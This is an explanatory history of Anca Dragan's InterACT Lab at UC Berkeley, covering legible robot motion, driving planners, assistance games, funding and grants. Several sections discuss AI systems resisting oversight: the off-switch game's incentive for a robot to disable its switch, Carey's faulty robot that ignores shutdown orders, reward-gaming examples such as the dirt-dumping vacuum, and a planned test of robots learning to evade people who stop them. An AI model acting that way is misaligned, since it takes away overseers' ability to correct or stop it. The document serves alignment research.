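# Anca Dragan's InterACT Lab at UC Berkeley: founding and history

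## How did the lab begin, and where does it sit at Berkeley?

The InterACT Lab (Interactive Autonomy and Collaborative Technologies) is a research group in the Department of Electrical Engineering and Computer Sciences (EECS) at the University of California, Berkeley, run by computer scientist Anca Dragan. The group began with algorithms for robots that share space with people. CITRIS, a University of California research institute, now lists AI alignment (getting robots, cars, language models and recommendation systems to do what people want) among its core problems. Dragan also directs AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, according to FAR.AI's profile *Anca Dragan*.

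The lab grew out of human-robot interaction, the study of how robots and people act on, predict and understand one another. A robot arm alone in a factory cage has to reach its goal and avoid collisions. When a person works beside it, the robot also has to account for how that person watches it, guesses what it will do next and moves accordingly.

Robots and other AI agents often choose their actions by maximizing a reward function, a formula that scores outcomes. People write this formula, and a small mistake in it can produce absurd behavior. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) repeats the textbook example of a vacuum robot that earns reward for each act of cleaning up dirt. The robot's best policy is to repeatedly dump and clean up the same dirt. Value alignment is the problem of getting an agent to pursue what people want, including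 whatever they failed to write down.

One approach, inverse reinforcement learning, infers a person's reward function from their behavior, assuming the person acts at least roughly optimally. A robot that watches someone's morning routine could learn that the person values coffee. It should then help the person get coffee but, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out, it should not adopt the person's reward function and seek coffee for itself.

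### Predictable and legible motion

Dragan came to these questions from motion planning. She earned her doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University's Robotics Institute, where Siddhartha Srinivasa advised her in the Personal Robotics Lab. In her thesis, *Legible Robot Motion Planning*, Dragan (2015) wrote that most robot motion is purely functional, meaning that it gets the job done without hitting anything. She added an observer to the planning problem and separated two properties that earlier work had often confused.

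Motion is predictable when it matches what an observer who knows the goal expects. It is legible when an observer who does not know the goal can infer it early and with confidence. When an arm reaches for the right-hand one of two objects on a table, people expect it to go straight there, but the first part of a straight reach could also lead to the object on the left. An arc that swings out to the right is less predictable but reveals the goal sooner. Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, tested the distinction on a simulated dot, a two-armed robot and a human, and found that the two properties can conflict in practice as well as in theory.

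Later in 2013 Dragan and Srinivasa, in *Generating Legible Motion*, gave a planner a way to produce such motion. They assumed that people expect efficient movement, and so assigned every path a cost C, with cheaper paths more expected. (In their examples C is half the squared speed, added up along the path, which favors smooth and direct reaches.) Say the arm has moved from its start S to a point Q. Write V_G(Q) for the lowest cost of getting from Q to a goal G. If the goals are equally likely beforehand, the observer's belief in G is

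P(G | path so far) ∝ exp( V_G(S) − V_G(Q) )

The cost already spent is the same whichever goal the arm is making for, so it cancels out. What matters is how much closer, in cost, the movement has brought the arm to each goal. The legibility score averages the probability of the true goal G* over the whole motion:

Legibility = ∫ P(G* | path up to t) · f(t) dt ÷ ∫ f(t) dt

The weight f(t) can be T − t, where T is the total duration, so that early moments count most.

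When two objects have equal cost from the start, the probability of the right-hand one reduces to 1 / (1 + exp(−d)), where d is the remaining cost of reaching the left object minus the remaining cost of reaching the right one. The example below shows the arithmetic with invented values of d, using three moments in place of the integral.

| Moment | Weight | Straight reach: d | Straight reach: probability | Arc to the right: d | Arc to the right: probability |
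|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 3 | 0.2 | 0.55 | 1 | 0.73 |
| Middle | 2 | 1 | 0.73 | 2 | 0.88 |
| Late | 1 | 3 | 0.95 | 3 | 0.95 |

The straight reach scores 0.68 and the arc 0.82. Both end in the same near-certainty, and the arc wins because it gets there earlier.

The planner starts from the most predictable path and alters it step by step to raise the score. This produced exaggerated sideways movement, a standard technique of Disney animators, although nobody had coded it in. In the two-object case, however, the score keeps rising without limit as the arm swings wider, whereas a real observer would eventually decide that the robot had broken down. Dragan and Srinivasa therefore capped the cost of the path at a value β and called the permitted range a trust region.

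The researchers ran an experiment to find where to set the cap. They recruited 320 people in the United States through Amazon's Mechanical Turk and had 297 samples after dropping incomplete answers and failed attention checks. Each participant watched a slow, 28-second video of a dot moving toward one of two goals and stopped it when they felt sure which goal it was heading for. Wrong answers scored zero, and correct answers scored higher the earlier they came. Different groups saw paths with different caps, seven in all, from the fully predictable path (labeled 0) up to 320. The cap had a significant effect on scores (F(6, 290) = 12.57, p < 0.001). Every cap from 20 upward scored higher than the predictable path, and the average score peaked at 40.

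The researchers had also expected legibility to fall at the largest settings, but in the main experiment it only stopped rising beyond 40. They noticed from individual scores that people shown the most exaggerated path either guessed at once or waited until the end, so the measure missed any confusion in between. They ran a follow-up with 90 people, who saw only the first half of the motion, then guessed the goal and rated their confidence. Confidence was highest at 40 (p = 0.03 across the three settings tested), and people at 320 were much more willing to believe that the dot was heading for neither goal (p < 0.001). The paper gives p = 0.45 for one pairwise comparison of confidence, which is almost certainly a misprint because its t value of 2.43 corresponds to about 0.02.

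This is decent evidence about dots on a screen, but Dragan and Srinivasa conceded that nobody knew which cost function captures what people expect from an arm with seven joints. Dragan's thesis partly addressed that gap with a study in which people shared a workspace with a physical robot. She reported that legible motion made teamwork more effective and fluent than predictable motion did, and that predictable motion in turn beat purely functional motion. The gain from predictable to legible was smaller than the gain from functional to predictable.

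A person watching a robot's legible motion infers its purpose from its behavior, doing informally what inverse reinforcement learning does with an algorithm. In Dragan's thesis, the person mostly makes this inference, while in much of the later Berkeley work the robot does.

### The opening of the lab

Dragan finished her doctorate and joined the Berkeley faculty in 2015, according to a 2018 speaker biography from CIPPRS, the Canadian society for image processing and pattern recognition. Those dates are consistent with *Anca Dragan* (2018), a profile by Constructor University, the German university where she took her first degree. It gives her age as 30 in April 2018 and 27 when she became a professor.

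The best founding date for the lab is 2015, the year of Dragan's appointment, though some secondary accounts say 2016. The lab seems to have had no formal opening apart from the appointment, which is normal, since a professor's group forms as the professor starts work and takes on students. An undated event notice, Cluj Life's *Robotics Today*, calls the lab Dragan's "latest project" and places it directly after her time at Carnegie Mellon.

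The lab's early aims continued from Dragan's thesis. In a biography for L4DC, a conference on learning and control, she wrote that the lab wanted to develop algorithms that account for how a robot coordinates with the people who use it, not just how it functions in isolation. She named assistive robots, manufacturing and autonomous cars as applications. She told RE-WORK, an events company, about robots that would help at home or in the factory and even gently guide people to better ways of doing a task.

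Dragan described the lab's equipment in *Dynamical Systems*, an interview for the Berkeley Scientific Journal (Craig, Chari and colleagues, 2017). The lab had a JACO, a Kinova robot arm with seven degrees of freedom, for physical collaboration. It also had a driving simulator, because experiments on a real road would have been dangerous. A volunteer sat at a steering wheel and pedals and watched a car on a monitor, in highway or city-intersection scenes.

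The studies from those first two years still dealt closely with what people infer from movement. One found that when an arm carries an object along a fixed path, its timing affects how heavy people think the object is. They take it to be light if the arm moves at a slow, steady pace, and heavier if the arm suddenly slows and then speeds up. Another study, on what driving style people want from an autonomous car, found that they tended to prefer a car more defensive than themselves, while believing that the style they had picked was their own. The lab had expected aggressive drivers to want an aggressive car and cautious drivers a cautious one. The result suggests that simply copying what people do, or asking them, may not reveal what they want. The lab also used the simulator to work on cars that take their own influence on other drivers into account when planning.

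### EECS, BAIR and CHAI

The lab is Dragan's group in EECS, where she holds her post. Biographies often mention it alongside two larger Berkeley bodies, and readers can easily mistake either one for its parent.

Berkeley AI Research (BAIR) is an umbrella for the university's AI groups. In October 2016, Huawei (2016) announced a $1 million fund for AI research at Berkeley and described BAIR as "newly founded", with over two dozen faculty and more than a hundred graduate students in fields from computer vision to robotics. The CIPPRS biography says Dragan helped found BAIR and sat on its steering committee. She was one of several founders. Embedded Vision Summit, an industry conference, credits the computer vision researcher Trevor Darrell with founding and co-leading BAIR, and CITRIS's *Pieter Abbeel* names the roboticist Pieter Abbeel as its co-director. Abbeel also directs his own group,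 the Berkeley Robot Learning Lab, so professors in BAIR can keep their own labs.

BAIR offers its members colleagues, space and a link to industry. In a post last updated in November 2020, BAIR announced a program in which Amazon, Google, Microsoft and other firms pay membership fees and run joint projects with Berkeley researchers. Students lead the design of those projects, and their home departments must approve the research before it starts. By then BAIR had over 30 faculty, but its new premises had room for only a little more than a dozen. Some of the partners' money goes to research, so a member group may benefit, but belonging to BAIR does not guarantee funding. BAIR also has no single research agenda. The work of its latest doctoral graduates, listed in BAIR (2026), ranges from robotics and computer vision to AI safety and AI for healthcare.

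The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) has a narrower focus, which from the start was value alignment. It is led by Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor and co-author of a standard AI textbook. Conn (2016), in *New Center for Human-Compatible AI*, described the plan as training AI systems to understand what a person really wants instead of relying on their initial programming. The center's notice of its launch grant is dated August 29, 2016 (Center for Human-Compatible AI, 2016).

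That grant gave UC Berkeley $5,555,550 over five years for the center, not for the InterACT Lab. The grantmaker, Open Philanthropy (2016), since renamed Coefficient Giving, named Dragan as one of seven co-principal investigators and collaborators under Russell. Three were at Berkeley (Abbeel, Dragan and the psychologist Tom Griffiths), two at Cornell and two at the University of Michigan. A co-principal investigator shares responsibility for a research program, but the title did not put Dragan in charge of CHAI or make her lab a branch of it.

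Russell estimated that the center, which had investigators at three universities, could spend $1.5 million to $2 million in its first year and later about $7 million a year. Open Philanthropy's original grant works out at roughly $1.1 million a year. TerraSwarm's *PI Pieter Abeel Co-Principal Investigator for New Center for Human-Compatible Aritificial Intelligence* (2016) mentions further grants from the Leverhulme Trust and the Future of Life Institute. Open Philanthropy renewed its support for CHAI in January 2021, and Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)* (2021) puts the renewal at $11,955,246 over five years. Some of this money may well have paid for work that Dragan's students did with the center, but it would be wrong to count either Open Philanthropy grant as the lab's income.

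CHAI mattered to the lab mainly for its subject. When Craig and colleagues asked Dragan why she had joined, she said that objectives for robots are hard to specify. She explained that designers overlook corner cases and new situations, and that the better a system gets at optimizing what they wrote, the more often it does something they did not want. She, Russell, Abbeel and the student Dylan Hadfield-Menell were already working on a remedy, the assistance game, in which the robot starts uncertain of the objective and must learn it from the person.

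## How did research on robots lead to questions of AI alignment?

The lab began working on alignment almost immediately after it was founded. In June 2016, Dragan and three Berkeley colleagues presented a planner for autonomous cars, and the first paper on the assistance game dates from the same month. In both projects, a robot infers a person's reward function from the person's behavior. The car uses what it infers to pursue its own goal, while the robot in the assistance game aims only to serve the person.

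### Planning around a driver's response

An autonomous car that treats other drivers as moving obstacles predicts where they will go and keeps out of their way. In heavy traffic it may never find a gap big enough to merge. Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, built a planner that also predicts how a driver will react to the car. Write x₀ for the starting positions and speeds, u_R for the car's planned steering and acceleration, and u_H for the driver's. R_R and R_H are their reward functions. The planner solves one optimization inside another:

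B(u_R) = the u_H that maximizes R_H(x₀, u_R, u_H)

Chosen plan = the u_R that maximizes R_R(x₀, u_R, B(u_R))

The inner line predicts the driver's best response B to any plan the car might try. The outer line picks the best plan for the car, given that predicted response. The researchers estimated R_H with inverse reinforcement learning. They recorded a person driving, described the driving by features such as speed, lane position and distance to other cars, and found the feature weights that made the recorded choices most likely.

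To move the car into a lane where a person is driving, a planner that treats the person as an obstacle merges behind them. The new planner predicts that the driver will brake, so it merges ahead. At a four-way stop, it sometimes backs up slightly because it predicts that the person will then go first. The optimization produced these maneuvers without anyone programming them.

Ten people then drove against the planner in a simulator. When Sadigh and colleagues gave the car extra reward for slowing the person down, it cut in front, and people drove more slowly than in the control condition (F(1, 160) = 228.54, p < 0.0001). The car also got people to change lanes by blocking two lanes, and more of them crossed an intersection first when it backed up. Drivers' behavior changed in the predicted direction but did not match the model closely. Sadigh and colleagues also assumed that drivers could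 foresee the car's next few moves, which is more plausible for a merge than for a long encounter.

The outer line does not ensure that the car's influence is good for the driver, since a car with a badly chosen R_R would use the same skill to maximize it. The model also used one fixed R_H for every driver. A companion paper from 2016 rewarded the car for reducing its uncertainty about the particular driver as well as for making progress. The car would edge toward the next lane to see whether the driver made room. *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues, 2018) combined the two projects and found that active probing clearly outperformed passive observation.

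### What people do and what they want

Watching people drive is a reasonable way to predict other drivers, but the lab's study of driving styles suggested that it is a worse way to learn how a passenger wants to be driven. In *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, first presented in 2017, Basu, Yang and colleagues (2018) had 15 students drive a simulated 9.6-mile track. In a later session, the students rode through some of the same situations in four styles: their own, an aggressive one, a defensive one and another participant's. The researchers changed the scenery and smoothed the recordings so that the students would not recognize their own driving.

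Depending on the task, 80% to 93% of participants preferred the driving style they thought was closest to their own. But 46% to 67% had misidentified their own style, and the styles they preferred were on average more defensive than their actual driving (p = 0.0121). This difference was significant on only two of the four tasks. The sample was small, and the p-value probably overstates the evidence because the test counted each person's choices on different tasks as separate data points.

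Dragan described to Craig and colleagues how a car could learn from people's choices between examples instead of copying their driving. A simulator at a car dealership would show the buyer two maneuvers, ask which was better, and pick each new pair to be as informative as possible.

In that interview, Dragan said she worked on alignment because objectives are hard to specify, a problem designers face as much as passengers do. In January 2017 she told the Future of Life Institute (2017), a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, that people already sometimes write down one constraint when they mean something more general. She suggested building safety in from the start rather than adding it to a capable system afterward, though she did not expect robots to revolt against humanity.

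### A game in which the person can teach

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues published the assistance game under the name cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL). It has two players, a human and a robot, who receive the same reward at every step. The reward depends on a parameter θ, which represents the human's preferences. The human knows θ, but the robot knows only how likely each value is. At every step, both players see the state of the world, act, and observe each other's action.

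Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the person acts as if no robot were watching, which rules out teaching the robot. In the paper's example, a robot helps a person make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ, with θ between 0 and 1. The person makes two items in any mix, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each.

Suppose that θ is 0.49 and that the robot starts with all values equally likely. Acting alone, the person would make two staples, worth 1.02, instead of one of each, worth 1.00. A robot that treats this as ordinary expert behavior learns only that staples are worth more. Its average estimate of θ falls to 0.25, and it makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the person makes one of each instead, a robot that expects to be taught can infer that θ is close to one half. It then makes 50 of each, worth 50, so the person gives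 up 0.02 on their own items but gains 4.1 on the robot's.

The person's slightly inefficient choice helps the robot infer what the person wants, just as the wide arc of a legible robot arm helps a person infer the robot's goal. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues drew this analogy to Dragan's earlier work.

CIRL problems take a lot of computation to solve. The 2016 paper reduced CIRL to a planning problem for a single agent with incomplete information, but the number of actions to consider still grew exponentially with the number of possible preferences. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) removed an exponential factor and relaxed the assumption that the human is perfectly rational. In the larger problems that could then be solved, the human taught and the robot interpreted the human's actions as teaching.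 But the human's behavior was computed as part of the solution, so the result does not show whether real people would teach this way. CHAI (2022) described its own work on assistance games with real people as "first forays".

### The off-switch game

A robot with a fixed objective has a reason to disable its off switch, because it cannot achieve the objective once it is off. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked whether uncertainty about the objective would change that. The robot in their game can take an action at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the human decide whether to switch it off.

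For example, the action might be worth +2 or −1 to the human, with equal chance. Acting at once then yields 0.5 on average, and switching off yields 0. If the human always judges correctly, deferring yields 1 on average, because the human allows the good action and blocks the bad one. If the human errs with probability p, deferring yields ½ × 2(1 − p) − ½ × p, or 1 − 1.5p, which is better than acting at once only if p is below one third.

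The table repeats the calculation for a more confident robot.

| Robot's probability that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of deferring | Deferring is better if p is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5 | 1 − 1.5p | 33% |
| 90% | 1.7 | 1.8 − 1.9p | 5% |
| 100% | 2 | 2 − 2p | never |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved the general version. With a rational human, deferring is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad. With a fallible human the outcome depends on a trade-off. If the robot's estimate of the action's value follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², its incentive to defer is

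Δ = σ² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · P(C)

Here π(U) is the probability that the human allows an action of value U, π′ is its slope, and C is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how closely the human's decisions follow the action's real value. The second is what the robot would expect to lose if the human overruled it at random. The paper gives the example of a car that should not defer to its only passenger, a toddler on the way to preschool, because the car knows where to go and the toddler cannot judge its driving.

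CHAI's 2022 report said the result showed that machines solving an assistance game let people switch them off. That claim is too strong without the condition on human error. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to arbitrary beliefs and patterns of human error. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) keeps the same caveat that a robot has less incentive to defer if it is too sure of what an irrational human wants.

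Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also pointed out two problems. A robot that is more uncertain than the evidence warrants is less useful, and the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from. Also, in their game the robot learns only from the human's decision. A robot with another source of information might disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself.

### Carey's objection

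These proofs assume that the robot has the right model of what it is uncertain about. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) built a game in which that assumption fails. The robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 if θ is 0 and −50 if θ is 1. The two values of θ are equally likely. In one case out of ten, a programmer's sign error makes the robot calculate +54 instead of −50.

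The faulty robot takes the risky action whatever the person recommends, because 2 and 54 are both better than 1. In 5% of cases θ is 1 and the robot is faulty, and the resulting losses lower the average payoff by 2.5. No outcome pays more than 2, so the average is negative. An off switch does not help, because the robot can still learn about θ from an order to stop, but its faulty reward function favors carrying on for both values of θ.

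Hard-coding the robot to obey shutdown orders raises the achievable average to 0.9, but the problem returns if the robot can avoid situations where the person could press the button. Carey tried rewarding the robot for accepting shutdown. A large reward made even a working robot shut itself down, and a reward that exactly offset the loss from shutdown failed as soon as avoiding the button brought a slight benefit.

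Carey's example does not contradict Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' theorem, because they had left misspecified models to future work. Earlier in 2017, Smitha Milli, working with Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and Russell, had proposed a partial remedy. The robot obeys for a trial period while checking whether its model predicts the person's orders, and it keeps obeying if the predictions are poor. Carey answered that this check can fail too, because a robot that cannot tell two different actions apart might predict the person perfectly and still do the wrong one.

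Carey preferred a small shutdown module, simple enough for engineers to verify, attached to a system with no incentive to remove it. His objection is a strong argument against relying on a robot's uncertainty about its objective as the only safeguard, because the off switch matters most when something else in the system has already gone wrong. But he thought CIRL could probably describe the kind of system he preferred, and a robot certain of the wrong objective would do no better in his game, so his objection is not an argument against giving robots that uncertainty.

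Even a correct model may leave the robot unsure of the person's goal. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) examines a robot that assumes the person is acting as if alone. Suppose one action is the only best choice under goal A and one of two equally good choices under goal B. If both goals were equally likely beforehand, seeing the action raises the probability of A only to two thirds, even with a perfectly rational person. In the solution studied in the paper, the person chooses actions that teach the robot the goal, and the robot interprets them accordingly, as in the earlier paperclip example.

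### Treating the written reward as evidence

Two months after Carey's paper, *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) addressed one common source of error, the reward function that a designer writes down. The paper called this function a proxy reward and treated it as evidence about what the designer wanted, given the situations the designer had in mind.

In the paper's example, an engineer called Alice builds a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She never thinks of lava, so her reward function does not penalize it. When the robot encounters lava, it drives straight into it.

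Let w be a candidate for the true weights on grass, dirt, lava and the target, and let w̃ be the weights Alice wrote. Let φ̃ be the average amount of each that the robot would encounter in the training environment M̃ if it followed w̃. The robot's updated belief is

P(w | w̃, M̃) ∝ P(w) · exp(β w·φ̃) ÷ Z(w)

The number β measures how good a designer Alice is. Z(w) sums the same exponential over every proxy she could have written, so a candidate w isn't favored just for rating every proxy highly. The training environment has no lava, so the lava entry of φ̃ is zero for Alice's proxy and for every alternative. The lava weight therefore drops out of the calculation, and the robot remains exactly as uncertain about lava as it was at the start.

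The robot still has to choose a route despite that uncertainty. As a made-up example, suppose a shortcut is worth 8 plus the unknown value of one lava square, and the way around is worth 6. If the robot considers lava values of +1, 0 and −5, the shortcut is worth 9, 8 or 3. Its average is 6.7, so a robot that compared averages would take it. But Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had the robot judge each plan by its worst case, which is 3 for the shortcut, so it goes around.

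They tested this in a grid world whose training maps had only dirt and grass around the target, while lava covered 5% of the test maps. A robot using the new method entered lava less often than one that took the proxy literally, even when it had only 50 raw sensor readings and no label for lava. The method did worse when the designer defined the reward using a classifier that sorted all terrain into the known types, because the classifier could then mistake lava for the target.

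The experiments used a simulated designer and small worlds. A robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will also avoid valuable things, such as a pot of gold. The method works only if the candidate rewards that the robot considers include the true one or something close to it, so Carey's objection still applies when they don't. The paper does handle the case of a designer who forgot something, which was the problem Dragan had described in her interviews.

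### Beyond robots

The driving research continued alongside this work. In *Hierarchical Game-Theoretic Planning for Autonomous Vehicles*, Fisac, Bronstein and colleagues (2018), including Dragan, used a simplified long-range game to guide a car's detailed short-range planning. They also modeled drivers' choices as partly random instead of perfectly rational. *Courteous Autonomous Cars* (2018), which Dragan also co-wrote, addresses the problem of a car that influences people purely for its own benefit. It formally defines courtesy for the planner to use, and recordings of real traffic suggested that courtesy helps explain how people drive. Milli, who had worked on inverse reward design, gave feedback on *Social Cohesion in Autonomous Driving* (2018), whose acknowledgments include her and the members of the lab.

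Recommendation systems and language models raise the same problem. Their designers train them on clicks or ratings, which are proxies for what people want. Their output can also change the people using them, much as the merging car changed how a driver drove. Dragan connected this problem to robotics in a talk covered in UC Tech News' *AI agents that do what we want*. She recalled that when she was a graduate student, roboticists focused on getting robots to complete tasks and paid little attention to defining the robots' objectives. She then applied lessons from robotics to language models.

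Two talks listed with Dragan's biography on Underline, a site for conference recordings, still treat human behavior as evidence about a hidden reward function, as the driving planner did in 2016. One, by Jessy Lin and colleagues, is about inferring rewards from language in context. The other, by Gaurav Ghosal and colleagues, concerns how assumptions about human rationality affect what a system learns from different kinds of feedback.

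The lab's descriptions of itself changed more slowly than its research. Around fall 2018, CITRIS introduced it as a group that enabled robots to work with and around people, with applications in collaborative manipulation and autonomous driving. The notice did not mention alignment, although the papers on the assistance game, the off switch and inverse reward design were already out. In her Underline biography, which dates from her time at Google DeepMind, Dragan wrote that alignment had been a core problem "since the lab's inception". The publication dates support her claim about the research, although the lab's 2018 profile described a robotics group.

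Dragan's interest in alignment did not depend on believing that human-level AI was near. In an undated statement for the Future of Life Institute, she wrote that she was "highly skeptical" that current progress would lead to general AI "anytime soon", but she was concerned that even capable but narrow tools could have side effects catastrophic for society. The statement is probably later than the 2018 notice, because its page lists her as an associate professor and the notice lists her as an assistant professor. Her Underline biography emphasizes future systems more, and describes her job at Google DeepMind as including preparing for more capable models and avoiding catastrophic risks.

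The lab still works on robotics. The recent CITRIS profile includes it, and CHAI's *Our People* describes the lab as working on algorithms for human-robot interaction.

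## Who has paid for the work, and which awards has it won?

The lab's best-documented funders are the National Science Foundation (NSF), a US government agency that pays for basic research, and Open Philanthropy, which also made the 2016 CHAI grant. NSF funded Dragan's work on robots, and Open Philanthropy funded AI safety. Some grants went to projects Dragan shared with other professors, and others went to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), an outside charity that provides services to university researchers.

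| Date | Funder | Recipient | Amount | Term | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2017 | NSF (CAREER grant IIS-1652083) | UC Berkeley, for Dragan | $461,807 | 5 years | Robots that account for their effects on people |
| September 2017 | NSF (award 1734633) | Four Berkeley professors, including Dragan | Not stated | 4 years | Robots that learn from several people |
| October 2017 | Open Philanthropy | UC Berkeley, for Sergey Levine and Dragan | $1,450,016 | 4 years | Tests of misspecified objectives |
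| After November 2022 | Open Philanthropy | BERI | $35,000 | One retreat | Lab discussion of risks from advanced AI |
| January 2025 | Open Philanthropy | BERI | $59,400 | Not stated | Support for the lab |
| February 2025 | Open Philanthropy | UC Berkeley | $775,000 | Not stated | Support for the lab |

The known amounts add up to about $2.8 million, but Dragan shared more than half of that with Levine. The total excludes any university support, such as salaries.

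### Federal grants

Dragan received a CAREER grant, which the National Science Foundation gives to professors early in their careers. It averaged about $92,000 a year. According to the grant's abstract, she wanted robots to interact with people using strategies generated by algorithms rather than designed by hand. A robot would have to consider what a person plans to do, what they expect from the robot and how much they trust it, none of which it can observe directly.

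Dragan proposed to treat the interaction as a game and then simplify it into an underactuated system, one that a controller can steer only partly. A crane operator, for example, moves the trolley directly but the hanging load only indirectly. In the driving research that supplied her preliminary evidence, the other driver was the part that could be influenced only indirectly. Another aim of the grant was to teach students to approach robotics from both a computational and a human perspective.

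Dragan shared the second NSF award with Ken Goldberg, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell. *SCHooL*, by Goldberg, Abbeel and colleagues, described a plan for several robots to learn together from several people. The test application was "surface decluttering", in which robots recognize objects on a table or other surface, pick them up and put them where they belong. The theory came partly from the assistance game, which Goldberg and colleagues' slides on the project explain in some detail, so federal robotics money also supported alignment research. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) credited the same NSF program, the National Robotics Initiative, for a study of what happens when a robot is wrong about whether a person is trying to teach it.

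By May 2023, Dragan was also part of a later NSF project on robot learning. *Collaborative Research* (Abbeel, Dragan and colleagues, 2023) lists two award numbers for the project but no amounts.

Acknowledgments in the lab's papers also point to military support. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) credits a Young Investigator award from the Office of Naval Research but does not name its holder. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) lists the same type of award, along with the Air Force Office of Scientific Research, the research center CONIX, the German Academic Exchange Service and a program of the defense research agency DARPA. When researchers from different groups write a paper together, they usually thank all their sponsors, so some of these may never have funded Dragan's lab.

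### The 2017 safety proposal

The two gifts of October 2017 were much larger than the CAREER grant. According to Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley — AI Safety Research*, Dragan and Levine, a Berkeley professor who works on robot learning, would each spend about 20% of their time on the project, with help from four graduate students. Open Philanthropy did not publish how the two professors would divide the money. An equal split would have given Dragan about $181,000 a year, roughly twice the yearly amount of her CAREER grant.

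Open Philanthropy hoped for progress on technical problems. It also wanted to encourage leading researchers to work on alignment, bring younger people into the field and help it grow. The professors could change their focus during the four years.

Levine and Dragan, in *An Empirical Exploration of AI Safety*, proposed to look for early signs of alignment problems in real robots. They found it plausible that the number of ways to misread a simple reward function grows exponentially with the complexity of the environment. If that is right, experiments in small grid worlds, like those in the inverse reward design paper, will miss many of the problems. They asked four questions:

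1. How far can current and near-future algorithms abuse or misinterpret simple instructions when a robot keeps learning in the real world?
2. What problems will such robots run into that AI safety researchers have not yet identified?
3. How well do existing remedies work, such as inverse reinforcement learning and estimates of uncertainty, and what new ones would help people oversee these robots?
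4. How obvious are the problems, and are there simple signs that would reveal them?

The researchers planned two types of experiment. In one, they would set tasks that invite failure, which can show what a failure looks like. For example, a mobile robot might have to deliver a container of liquid, a job that is easier if it empties the container first. In the other, robots would run continuously in the real world, possibly around people, because only this type can show how often failures happen when nobody has arranged them.

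Levine and Dragan also planned to study how a robot's early experience biases its later choices. In one of Levine's earlier experiments, a robot learning to grasp objects came to overwhelmingly prefer rubber erasers because it had learned early on how to pick them up.

The researchers also planned to test human oversight by having people physically stop a robot or guide it through its task while it continued to maximize a fixed reward function. They wanted to know whether the robot would learn to get around these people, how long that would take, and whether its methods would work on others. This would have tested, on a physical robot, the incentive that the off-switch game describes in theory. They also planned to record the words, gestures and pushes that untrained people use to correct a robot, and to design new controls based on these.

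Levine and Dragan argued that such experiments would identify the most important safety problems of the next five years. They also expected the experimental methods to stay useful even if later AI systems turned out very different.

### What the project produced

There seems to be no public final report on the project or published account of the oversight tests. Several of the lab's papers on misspecified objectives credit Open Philanthropy. The 2017 gifts probably funded them, but Open Philanthropy was also funding CHAI at the time, and the acknowledgments do not identify a grant.

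The closest match is *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018), which studies a robot arm. A person might push the arm away from her body while it is carrying a cup. The robot's model includes its distance from the table but not its distance from people. If the push also lowers the arm a little, the robot wrongly learns that she wants the cup closer to the table.

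Bobu and colleagues had the robot check whether the push was an efficient way to cause the change it noticed. Write u for the forces that the person applied at the joints, u* for the smallest forces that would have had the same effect on the features the robot knows about, and k for the number of joints. The robot computes

β̂ = k ÷ [2(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²)]

In a made-up example, a person pushes a robot arm with seven joints, and the push has a squared size of 10. If the most efficient push would have had a squared size of 9, β̂ is 3.5, and the person probably meant to change the height. If a gentle downward push with a squared size of 3 would have been enough, β̂ is only 0.5. The person was probably correcting something that the robot's model leaves out, so the robot barely changes its estimate of what the person wants.

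Twelve people tested the idea by pushing the lab's JACO arm to correct its distance from the table, its distance from themselves or the angle of the cup. The researchers then varied which of these features the robot's model included, so the same push could be relevant in one analysis and irrelevant in another. Relevant pushes had significantly higher β̂ (F(1, 521) = 9.91, p = 0.0017). In a second study, where the arm learned during the task, the method reduced unintended learning.

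These results help answer the proposal's third question, which is about remedies. They provide little evidence about robots that learn for months in the real world. Levine did not co-author the paper. A follow-up, *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020), also credits Open Philanthropy and the Air Force.

It is hard to say which grant paid for which result. *Learning from Extrapolated Corrections* (2018) acknowledges support from Open Philanthropy, the Air Force and an NSF CAREER grant together. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (2019), which Dragan and Levine wrote with the student Sid Reddy, acknowledges partial support from a graduate fellowship from the chipmaker NVIDIA.

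### Why some grants went through a charity

Open Philanthropy's smaller grants for the lab went to BERI. The first, of $35,000, paid for a retreat where Dragan's group would discuss potential risks from advanced AI. Open Philanthropy described it as following support from November 2022, so it came after that month.

In *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — Core Support and CHAI Collaboration*, Open Philanthropy said it funded BERI's work with CHAI in July 2017 partly because academic institutions often struggle to spend flexibly on technical and administrative help. BERI offers researchers equipment, software, food, travel and hired experts. In *Should there be a BERI for animal welfare or global poverty?* (2022), BERI's head, who posts as sawyer, gave examples of spending that can be slow or awkward through a university, including hiring a research assistant for a month at two days' notice,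 paying contractors abroad and buying from a supplier the university does not support.

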